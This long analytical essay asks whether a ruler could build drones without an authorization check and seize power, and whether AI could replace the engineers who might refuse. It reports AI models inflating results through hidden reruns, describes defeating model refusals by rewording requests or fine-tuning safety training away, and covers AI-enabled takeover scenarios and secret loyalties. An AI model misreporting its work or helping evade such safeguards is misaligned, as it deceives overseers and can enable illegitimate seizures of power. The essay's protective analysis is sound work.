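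The remaining idea is pledges. Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, signed the same 2018 pledge as Dean, but it didn't prevent the Gemini deal. Turner concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm" and wants binding contracts and independent auditors instead. Forethought is more hopeful and proposes a coalition of AI researchers who would pledge individually, partly to avoid antitrust trouble, and back their pledges with boycotts. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945. The federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control, and its scientists had more influence on that law than they'd had on the bomb during the war.

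Engineers, like soldiers, don't want to refuse alone, and organising does help with that. According to Lee (2026), the organisers of the joint letter in February argued that the Pentagon's pressure works only while staff don't know where others stand. A pledge could take effect only once, say, 500 people had signed it, so that no early signer would be exposed. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a campaign by Microsoft workers with helping to reduce the company's ties to the Israeli military, although the unit that lost Microsoft's service reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

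A pledge to refuse would still fail against a ruler who needs only 30 willing people. A pledge to report might work better, because it would commit the 13 who turned the job down to reporting it. They would have to know in advance whom to tell, and that person would need the legal right to hear the report and some power to act on it.

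## Can AI systems replace the engineers?

The ruler of the invented country needs about 120 people to build 3,000 drones without the authorization check, and about 30 of them have to know that it is missing. AI might let the ruler build them with far fewer people, or with none.

### A factory with nobody in it

Davidson and colleagues describe a "rapid, secret build-out" in which AI systems do the weapons research and robots do the manufacturing, so no human helper remains who could refuse or leak. In their illustration, a company automates AI development, then office work, then manual work, and replaces all its own employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack military and government officials and then patrol the capital.

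A head of state could attempt something similar through procurement. Davidson and colleagues cite the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit as an example of an office whose projects get less oversight than usual. Of the four ways they describe to stage a coup with military AI, only the build-out works even if the armed forces haven't adopted such AI yet.

The scenario assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons and is cheap enough to run in huge numbers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leading company could run between a million and ten billion such systems by 2030. A system that worked ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do a month's thinking in a day. The scenario also assumes that robots match human factory workers, that the AI obeys the plotters, and that nobody else has anything comparable. When Davidson and colleagues published the scenario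 in April 2025, they described these abilities as far beyond what AI could do at the time.

The ruler in the example needs much less, because the drones already have a design and a factory. AI has come closer since then in some kinds of work than in others.

### Three days of programming

AI systems are closest to replacing engineers in software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, at least when a computer could check the answer, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

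The doubling time is more reliable than the task length itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever the assumptions. But errors in estimating how long people take to do the tasks could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. If the same is true of the newest figure, 27 hours, the true length could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

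An engineer might need three working days, or 24 hours, to write drone software that doesn't check for signatures. Models can now do tasks of about that length. This task also suits them unusually well, because sending an unsigned test order shows at once whether the software works. If a model fails half the time, the ruler can run it again. Three weeks of testing would be 120 hours of work. The length of task that models can do would have to double a little over twice to reach that, which would take about eight months if the trend continues. But much of that testing is flying drones, and METR's tasks are largely software.

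American rules would keep at least one person involved. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It encourages the Pentagon's programmers to use AI but treats the resulting code as "unverified input". A human has to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security, and an authorization check should count as one. Programmers must also keep a record of the models they used. If an AI system dropped the signature module, there would be a record and a reviewer who knew about it. But one loyal reviewer is enough to satisfy the rule, and the executive could withdraw it, since the Pentagon's own chief information officer issued it.

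### When there is no answer to check

A ruler who wants a weapon that can beat those with the check, rather than copy them, may need original research, and AI is weaker at that. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying earlier work, and Fable 5's achieved no gain.

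Both models also exaggerated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then playing down the reruns in their reports or leaving them out. An AI weapons designer that did this could report a hit rate that the drones would never reach in use. A ruler who had dismissed the engineers who could have repeated the tests might find out only on the day of the coup.

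Two newer models still didn't fully match the human invention, even though it was probably in their training data. Other tests suggest the same weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of Epoch's staff, including graphic design and research planning. The two best models scored 65 per cent on average. An employer could probably shrink a department with such a model, but would still want people to do the remaining third of the work.

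The evidence is stronger that research is getting faster with people still in charge. In a study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, METR estimated that recent progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding and adds that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A week later Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster.

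That makes the build-out scenario more plausible within a few years. But AI systems that double the speed of a laboratory's researchers could not necessarily run the laboratory without them, and designing a weapon also involves building prototypes and seeing how they fail.

### Brackets, dishes and laundry

Robots have further to go than software. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind tried its newest robot models on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid took metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order with 96 per cent success. Google didn't disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

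A 96 per cent success rate is less impressive over a long job. If assembling a drone took 20 steps and a robot got each one right 96 per cent of the time, it would finish only about 44 per cent of the drones (0.96²⁰) without a mistake. Somebody would have to find and repair the rest.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten simulated household and factory tasks. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. The task most like assembling a drone was fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and it succeeded at that every time. But the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

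Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model fully finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark on real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. If a drone needed 20 tasks of that difficulty, assembly would take ten hours, the same as the earlier guess for a human worker, and cost $2,300. Assembling 3,000 drones would cost $6.9 million, which a ruler could afford. The failure rate is a bigger obstacle, because a robot that fails about nine in ten of these tasks is unlikely to complete the order.

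Playground, which sells robot evaluations, projects that if progress continued for a year at the pace since September, the best model would finish nine in ten of these tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection extrapolates a year of progress from three months of results, so I wouldn't rely on it much, but the range shows how quickly this part of the argument could go out of date.

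Replacing the 30 production workers in the example with robots would also do less for secrecy than it might seem, because those workers probably don't know the secret. A ruler gains more by replacing the 30 programmers and testers, who do know it.

### Can AI design the drone itself?

Computers can already produce drone designs in bulk. In *AircraftVerse* (2023), Cobb, Roy and colleagues published 27,714 designs for small aircraft, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each design comes with a 3D model and simulated results, such as how far the aircraft could fly. The collection is meant partly for training AI to design better aircraft. Simulation can narrow down what engineers need to try, but it doesn't show that a factory could build the aircraft or that they would survive a crosswind.

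Electronics may be more relevant to the authorization check. In December 2025 Quilter, a Californian company, announced that its AI had laid out the circuit boards of a small computer with 843 components, and that the computer started up at the first attempt. Quilter said the work took people 38.5 hours and estimated that it would have taken 428 without the AI. If designers had built the authorization check into a drone's flight controller, a ruler would need a new controller to leave out the check, and a tool like this could shorten the design work by weeks. People would still have to choose the components, then manufacture the controller and fly it.

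These are aids to engineers. There is no well-documented case of AI taking a weapon from a requirement to mass production without them.

### Twenty people or none

Cutting a programme from 500 people to 20 is therefore much more realistic than cutting it to none, and it gives the ruler most of the benefit. In the toy model of the race, a 500-person programme had a 70 per cent chance of a timely leak, assuming every helper was equally likely to talk. If machines did 96 per cent of the work and 20 people did the rest in the same 24 months, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

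That is probably too favourable to the ruler. In a team of 500, most people see only their own part, whereas twenty people who supervise AI across the whole programme will all know the programme's purpose. If only 125 of the 500 knew the secret, each would need a 1 in 1,250 chance of leaking it each month, instead of 1 in 5,000, to produce the same 70 per cent. The following results apply that higher rate to twenty people, still with a response time of 12 months.

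| People | Human work left (person-months) | Build time | Chance of a timely leak by an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, of whom 125 know | 12,000 | 24 months | 70% |
| 20, who all know | 480 | 24 months | 17% |
| 20, who all know, with faster machines | 280 | 14 months | 3% |
| None | 0 | However long the machines take | 0% |

The leak rates are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Most of the fall comes from dismissing the first 480 people. In the third row, the shorter build time also helps the ruler, because a leak is useful only in the first two months.

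Dismissing the last 20 people would remove the remaining risk of an insider leak, though outsiders could still notice the purchases or test flights. In late 2026, it would also make the build take much longer, and the work might never finish, because nobody would be there to fix a jammed robot or catch errors in a model's test reports. A ruler who could wait might accept a slower programme to prevent insider leaks, but a programme that stops at the first broken conveyor would be useless.

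The last 20 engineers also have more power than any 20 of the 500 had. If each is the only person who understands one part of the programme, a single resignation could delay the ruler by months. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of resigning, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent.

The risk of secret loyalties is another reason for a ruler to keep a few engineers. Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of an AI company could build systems that appear to serve their owner while secretly working for somebody else, and that these systems could pass their loyalties on to the weapons they design. A ruler who had dismissed every engineer would have nobody left to check for this, and the company's chief executive might end up controlling the drones.

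### An engineer that obeys the law

The argument that AI could replace the engineers assumes that the AI will follow instructions. The AI might refuse to leave out the authorization check, in which case the ruler would have to persuade it instead of human engineers.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that designers build AI agents to comply with a broad set of laws, even when the person giving the orders wants the agents to break them. They call the opposite an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its boss and will break the law for him. They want compliance built in because the threat of prison, which discourages human henchmen, does not deter a machine. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and governments in particular would have to use law-following agents.

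Some developers already have rules about seizing power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. The reasoning resembles the case for the human veto, since a power grab needs "many hands" and Anthropic wants Claude to count as one of them and refuse to help. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ruled out persecution and mass surveillance.

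These rules would probably stop a ruler who described the whole plan for a coup. But a ministry would ask for drone software without the signature module and give an innocent reason. Unless a statute requires the check, leaving it out is legal, so an AI that followed the law perfectly would have no reason to object. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems usually know less than people about what is going on around them, so a user can fool them with false reports of recent events.

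Instructions can also conflict. In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. The robots then follow some illegal orders.

An AI system that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it controls a machine. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in writing, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The experiments were designed to provoke failures, so such accidents would be rarer in ordinary use. Still, an AI system that would refuse an order to attack demonstrators might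 fail to recognise them when it is controlling a drone.

### A ruler with a model trained to obey

An AI's refusal is also easier to get around than an engineer's. If a model refuses a request, the ruler's staff can reword it and try again, whereas 13 engineers who turn down a job all know about it. If the model refused 99 per cent of wordings and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts worked would be more than 99 per cent. The company that runs the model might notice 500 strange requests about drone signatures, but nobody outside the ministry would see them if the model ran on the ministry's own computers.

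The ruler may be able to get a model that doesn't refuse. AI companies keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which they train not to refuse, and Davidson and colleagues expect that a head of state could demand unrestricted access on grounds of national security. In June 2025 Anthropic announced models for American security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The Pentagon later feared that Claude might refuse permitted work, and this fear helped Anthropic's opponents win in the appeals court. A government may therefore treat a tendency to refuse as a product defect.

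If a model can be downloaded, the ruler's staff can train it to stop refusing. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. Developers have since looked for ways to make such training harder, but the ruler can choose an older model without such protections.

The objection to the authorization check therefore also applies to refusal by AI: whoever trains the next model can leave it out. But very few organisations can train a leading model, while hundreds of companies can build a drone. If only the best models could design a weapon that overpowers the checked arsenal, and their makers kept the weights from the ruler, refusal could delay the build-out scenario until the ruler had an equally good model that obeyed. It would hardly delay the ruler of the invented country,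 who needs only three days of programming, which an obedient model or one loyal engineer could do.

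## How small an unchecked force could defeat a checked arsenal?

The ruler of the invented country has so far ordered 3,000 drones to overpower 2,000, on the assumption that the new force must outnumber the old one. If 300 were enough, a factory making 444 a month would finish them in about three weeks instead of seven months, and hardly any opponent could respond in time. People who seized power in the past often used only a tiny part of their country's forces.

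### Ten men in Ghana

Davidson and colleagues argue that a plotter might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces. They cite three figures from *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin: 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Other sources broadly support the numbers, but two of the three cases are less impressive than they sound. Davidson and colleagues date the Gabonese coup to 1963, but it happened in February 1964. About 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police dragged President Léon M'ba from his bed without firing a shot, in a country whose whole army had about 600 men. French paratroopers restored him to office two days later, and Marshall, in *Conflict Trends in Africa*, doesn't classify the coup as successful.

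The Dahomey figure of 60 is sound. Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* gives the same number, all paratroopers, and the University of Central Arkansas' *Dahomey/Benin (1960-present)* dates the coup to 17 December. The president, General Christophe Soglo, had been trying to use the army to break strikes. Major Maurice Kouandété used his units to depose Soglo instead because he disliked this work, a motive that drones sent to break the strikes would not have had.

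Probably eight men, not ten, started the coup in Ghana, and they did not complete it alone. Meredith and Duodu's *People power — Mark II — for Ghana* reports that somebody had warned President Hilla Limann of the date. Eight dismissed soldiers seized three armoured cars and drove around the main barracks in Accra calling for support. They got little response for several hours, until word spread that Jerry Rawlings, who had led an earlier coup, was behind them and the garrison joined in. Talking Drums (1983) also counts about eight men and blames Limann for failing to mobilise the army against them. The CIA's *Ghana* (1982) describes less support, with a few enlisted men joining early and most of the military staying apathetic. In both accounts, the eight never had to fight Ghana's army.

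Small forces were common in coups elsewhere too. Baynham counts 500 of 10,000 soldiers as taking part in Ghana's 1966 coup. *The Barrel of a Gun* (First, 1970) describes perhaps a dozen men, mostly privates, starting the mutiny that ended Sierra Leone's military government in 1968.

But a list of successful coups leaves out the small groups that failed, and some large groups failed too. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers assassinated several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts that they lost within days because the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Eight men succeeded in Accra, so the size of the force can't be the main explanation.

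### Officers who back the likely winner

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more popular side wins. He draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

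An officer's expectations about who will win can outweigh his politics, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose being on the winning side is worth 10 to him, being on the losing side is worth −10, and standing by the constitution is worth an extra 2 whoever wins. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, joining them is worth 20*p* − 10 and staying loyal is worth 12 − 20*p*, so he joins when *p* is above 55 per cent. Without his preference for the constitution, the threshold would be 50 per cent. That preference therefore moves the threshold by only five points, while a convincing radio broadcast might move his estimate of *p* from 20 to 80 per cent.

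Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Australian Outlook explains what Singh calls "making a fact", which means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. The plotters' broadcast needs to say that resistance is over more than it needs to explain why the president deserved to go. Senior generals are better at this than lieutenants because they have more influence over what other officers hear. The bluff can also work against a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but they called off their attack on parliament after his side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the coup.

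Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied closely were in Ghana, and the sample begins in 1950, so it leaves out Tokyo, where soldiers obeyed the emperor because they thought him divine. The advice about broadcasts is also dated. Turkish plotters took over a television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In Benin in December 2025, mutineers briefly held the national television station and made their announcement, according to 21st Century Chronicle's *Revealed*. But loyal troops drove them out with help from Nigerian jets.

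### Does this work on machines?

If the checked arsenal receives valid signatures, it will attack the ruler's force whatever its chance of winning. Its drones don't respond to radio broadcasts or to expectations about which side will win, so nobody can bluff them into changing sides.

Drones don't listen to the radio, which should be an advantage for the defenders, but these drones can't act without authorization from people who do. Two of the five signatories are on the ruler's side, so the speaker, the judge and the inspector must all sign to defend parliament. Each of them has to guess whether the others will sign and what will happen to those who did if the ruler wins. The coordination game now involves three people instead of hundreds of officers, and the ruler can block the drones by frightening any one of the three into not signing.

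A ruler can be more confident that an unchecked force will obey. Davidson and colleagues note that anyone staging a coup has to work out who would support them. They expect the same problem with military AI that wasn't trained with coups in mind, because it may be unclear beforehand whether it would obey. A ruler who orders an unchecked force for the purpose avoids much of this uncertainty, because the drones' obedience can be tested in an exercise. A general planning a coup can't safely test a battalion that way.

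The historical cases also understate the ruler's advantage. The plotters in Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana had to remove somebody from the presidential palace, while the ruler already lives there, controls the state broadcaster and can announce that the parliament is the side breaking the law. The new force has to stop a legislature from meeting and a court from sitting, and keep anybody from intervening.

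### Two signatures that never arrive

The authorization check can itself be the main obstacle to using the old, checked arsenal against an unchecked force. Suppose the invented country had adopted the stricter rule, which requires four approvals out of five. One evening the ruler sends 300 unchecked drones to surround parliament and the supreme court. Within minutes, the speaker, the judge and the inspector sign an order to use the checked arsenal, but they need a fourth signature before they can use it.

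The minister and the chief of staff can help the coup without openly joining it, by asking for more information or switching off their phones. Because the other 2,000 drones never leave their depots, the ruler's 300 have won by morning, and 30 might have been enough.

Davidson and colleagues raise a similar possibility in a footnote, where they note that a flaw in the command structure could let a head of state stop military AI from opposing a coup, even if the head of state could not order the AI to carry one out. An approval rule can have this flaw by design, because the number of refusals that stops the AI from attacking the public also stops it from defending the public.

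The next table assumes that the ruler controls two signatories under every rule. The last column gives the chance that enough of the other signatories can sign on the night, if each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being free and reachable.

| Rule | Others the ruler must win over to attack | Others who must sign to defend | Chance that enough can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | None | 2 of 3 | 90% |
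| 3 of 5 | 1 | All 3 | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | Impossible | 0% |
| 5 of 9 | 3 | 5 of 7 | 85% |

With five signatories, any change that makes an attack on the public harder also makes a defence harder. Requiring five signatures out of nine is better than three out of five on both counts, because the ruler has to win over three people instead of one to use the arsenal, and arrest three instead of one to ground it. The larger panel would be slower in a war, and it helps only if the ruler doesn't appoint the extra members. The 80 per cent figure is also optimistic, because a ruler who plans arrests will try to make them all at once.

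It would be a serious mistake to let the threshold fall when signatories go missing, so that a majority of those who respond is enough. The ruler could then arrest the speaker and the judge, leaving three people to respond. Two of them are the ruler's own, so they could send all 2,000 drones against the public.

### A separate rule for defence

Another answer is to make defence easier to approve than attack. In the invented country, the rules might let any two of the speaker, the judge and the inspector send drones to protect parliament and the supreme court. The minister and the chief of staff could then no longer block the deployment by doing nothing. The order would expire after 12 hours, and the drones would reject any order to leave a small area around the two buildings.

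Defence is hard to define. Ghana's officers said in 1966 that they had acted out of patriotic duty, and almost everyone who seizes power claims to be saving the country. Under this rule, the speaker and the judge could declare a lawful election void, refuse to leave the building and use the drones against the police who came to remove them. The people who wrote the rule may have been thinking of the ruler's drones, but the speaker and the judge, if frightened, could also use it against protesters outside parliament, who would be inside the protected area.

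Limiting what the weapons can hit would reduce this danger. Ukraine already uses small interceptor drones to bring down Russian attack drones. If the easier rule covered only interceptors built to chase other aircraft, the defenders could protect parliament from the unchecked force without gaining a convenient weapon against people. A determined person could still fly an interceptor into a crowd, and interceptors wouldn't stop policemen from walking in to arrest the speaker.

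The signatories could also approve a defence in advance, through a standing order, renewed every month, for the interceptors to attack any armed drone that enters the airspace over parliament without permission. Arresting the signatories on the night would then not stop the defence until the order ran out. But a standing order leaves less room for judgment, since the interceptors would also attack a drone that had entered by mistake. The ruler might also obtain the signal that identifies permitted drones and give it to the unchecked force.

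### If the two forces fight

Suppose the signatures do arrive. The ruler's bluff has failed, and firepower matters again.

A simple 1916 model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester gives a rough estimate of how large a force the ruler needs. It assumes that every surviving weapon can keep shooting at any enemy weapon. Each side then loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number of enemy weapons left, and a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. To defeat 2,000 equally good drones that all fight together, the ruler needs slightly more than 2,000. A ruler with only 1,000 would need drones four times as effective.

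Suppose the 2,000 drones sit in 20 depots, 100 in each, and the signatories must approve a separate order for every depot. If the drones arrive one depot at a time, the ruler's force can fight each group of 100 in turn. It then has to overcome a strength of 20 × 100², or 200,000, instead of 2,000², or 4 million, so about 450 drones would be enough. More generally, defenders who arrive in *g* equal groups can lose to a force √*g* times smaller than their own.

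Lanchester's law fits real battles poorly, and it doesn't describe drones that blow themselves up. If each drone can destroy at most one other, splitting the defenders into groups gives the ruler no advantage, so the ruler again needs about 2,000. Even so, defeating the same checked arsenal might take 2,000 drones if its signatories approve one order quickly, a few hundred if they approve it piecemeal, and almost none if two people can block it.

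Better technology could lower these numbers further. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that new weapons have often let small forces beat larger ones, and gave the English longbow at Agincourt as an example. A ruler who copies the old drone and changes nothing except removing the authorization check would not have this advantage.

### Taking a capital and holding it

Surrounding two buildings for a night takes far less force than controlling the people who live around them. Gabon's plotters held the airport, the post office and the radio station with 150 men, but could not stop a determined opponent who arrived two days later.

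Military planners often estimate that pacifying a hostile population takes 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, popularised this ratio in 1995. He took it largely from British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, and compared it with the two or three police officers per 1,000 people needed in a peaceful American city. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies gave a range of 20 to 25, but warned that the right number depends on the situation.

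The evidence for a fixed ratio is weak. In 2006 John McGrath, an army historian, calculated an average of about 13 troops per 1,000 residents from a different set of campaigns. In 2011 Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War and found no support for 20 per 1,000 as a threshold for success. Larger forces did somewhat better, but troop numbers alone predicted little.

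For a capital of three million people, the rule of thumb gives 60,000 troops and police. McGrath's average gives about 40,000, and ordinary policing at 2.5 per 1,000 gives 7,500. The ruler has 3,000 drones, or one per 1,000 inhabitants. If each can fly for half an hour and then needs an hour and a half to return and recharge, only 750 are in the air at any time, or one for every 4,000 people. By this measure the unchecked force is far too small, and its drones also can't search a flat or question a witness.

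But unlike a foreign army, the ruler can try to govern through the capital's existing 7,500 police officers, and most residents will probably go to work the next day whoever is in charge. Police officers are in the same coordination game as soldiers. If they believe the ruler has won, they may turn up for their shifts, and the drones need only deal with the few places where somebody resists. If the police stay at home, or the population stops cooperating, 3,000 drones can kill many people but can't govern a city. So the human veto that the ruler escaped on the first night returns within a week, unless machines have already replaced the police.

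### Guards that turn on their masters

An unchecked force would resemble the presidential guard, an old institution that answers to the ruler and stands outside the ordinary army. Researchers use the term "counterbalancing" for setting up such rivals to the army. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin, 2021) describes the data De Bruin compiled on counterbalancing in 110 countries over fifty years.

Rival forces make coups more likely to fail. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, and the share is lower against rulers who have set up such forces. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that this happens mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. A guard that the plotters would probably disband has a lot to lose if they win. De Bruin chose 16 attempts to study in detail, and 12 of them failed. Because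 the cases were selected, this isn't a general failure rate.

Guards also protect the ruler physically. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 succeeded more often when the plotters captured the leader, and that capture was less likely where a presidential guard existed.

Creating a rival force can backfire by provoking the army. De Bruin finds that counterbalancing doesn't reduce the number of coup attempts, and that a new rival force raises the risk of one in the following year. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also concedes that the cause might run the other way, since rulers who already fear a coup are the most likely to create a new force. When a coup does happen, an armed rival makes it more likely to grow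 into a civil war, so letting two sets of signatories command drones against each other also risks civil war.

Presidential guards sometimes overthrow the leaders they protect. They led the recent takeovers in Guinea, Niger and Gabon, according to ISS Africa's *Africa's three waves of coups*. The day after Niger's guard overthrew the president in 2023, a Liberian general, Prince C. Johnson III, urged leaders in the region to limit the power of such guards, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). The chief of staff of Niger's army backed the guard, although people had expected the army to rescue the president. In Burkina Faso in 2015, by contrast, the army forced the guard to give up power within about a week.

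A guard made of drones would not resist being disbanded. It has no pay to protect and no commander with ambitions, although whoever controls its software might be ambitious. For a ruler, that removes the main drawback of a presidential guard. The officials who must sign the checked arsenal's orders are in much the same position as De Bruin's soldiers. A speaker or a judge who will lose office if the ruler wins has a strong reason to sign an order to resist.

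This research applies only loosely to the ruler's case. De Bruin studied soldiers overthrowing rulers, mostly in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States, and left out rulers who seize extra power for themselves. But the army would probably resent the new force here too. Officers who learn that the ruler is building a force that can operate without them have a strong reason to act while they still have troops to command. An eight-month rebuild would be finished before the risky first year was over.

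## Does a delay of months or years give opponents time to act?

The twelve-month response time, *R*, in the model of the race was only a guess. South Korea's president sent troops into the legislature in December 2024, and so many people later testified about that night that their actual response times can be measured almost to the minute.

### Two hours and 35 minutes

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December. He was angry that the opposition-controlled National Assembly had cut his budget and kept impeaching his officials. His decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own. But the constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's 300 members end martial law, so lawmakers and soldiers hurried to the building.

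Police had blocked the entrances by about 23:00, and some lawmakers climbed the walls. The special forces came by helicopter and needed clearance to cross Seoul. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. This delayed the troops by 40 minutes. When they broke in through the windows, Assembly staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers. At 01:02 the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied at about 04:30.

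Other officers held back too. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. All seven legal officers at the military's counterintelligence command objected to a plan to seize the election commission's servers. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, also received an order to drag lawmakers out, but later said, "I did not relay it," according to OPB's *South Korea's president faces an impeachment vote* (2024).

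In the ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Constitutional Court said the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Yoon was still telling commanders to break down the chamber doors about 12 minutes before the vote, and if the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, the vote might well not have happened. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the court that later sentenced Yoon to life in prison didn't consider his plan very sophisticated. Yoon might have succeeded with a better plan or with troops that couldn't stall.

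Removing Yoon from office took longer. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. A week later, 11 days after the declaration, 204 members voted to impeach him, which suspended him immediately. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, after 111 days on the case. It had taken 63 and 91 days to decide the cases of two earlier presidents, according to Hong (2025) in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

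The 11 days matter more than the four months for stopping a rebuild, because a suspended president can't give orders to a drone factory. But an impeached American president keeps all the powers of the office unless two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict, which has never happened.

### The eight months before

All these times start from Yoon's televised declaration, but he had begun preparing much earlier. He reportedly told several security chiefs at a dinner in late March 2024 that he would declare martial law soon. The defence minister objected, and in September Yoon replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, an old school friend.

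Opposition politicians noticed, and by September some were saying publicly that Yoon was preparing martial law, but they had no proof and his office called the claim groundless. His next step came in about October, when military drones flew to Pyongyang, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for the flights, which were meant to provoke North Korea and give him a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

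Yoon spent about eight months preparing, roughly the time the rebuild in the invented country would take. His opponents suspected him three months before he declared martial law and still couldn't prevent it. They defeated him that night because soldiers and officials held back, which weapons without an authorization check would not do. South Korea is therefore poor evidence that people react to preparations, although it is good evidence that they react quickly once soldiers are in parliament.

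### When years weren't enough

Hungary's opposition had far more time. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 per cent of the seats in parliament, enough to impose a new constitution by itself, as *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012) points out. Over the next two years, Fidesz narrowed the constitutional court's powers and added judges, created a new media regulator and rewrote the election rules. It also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which opened up many senior posts.

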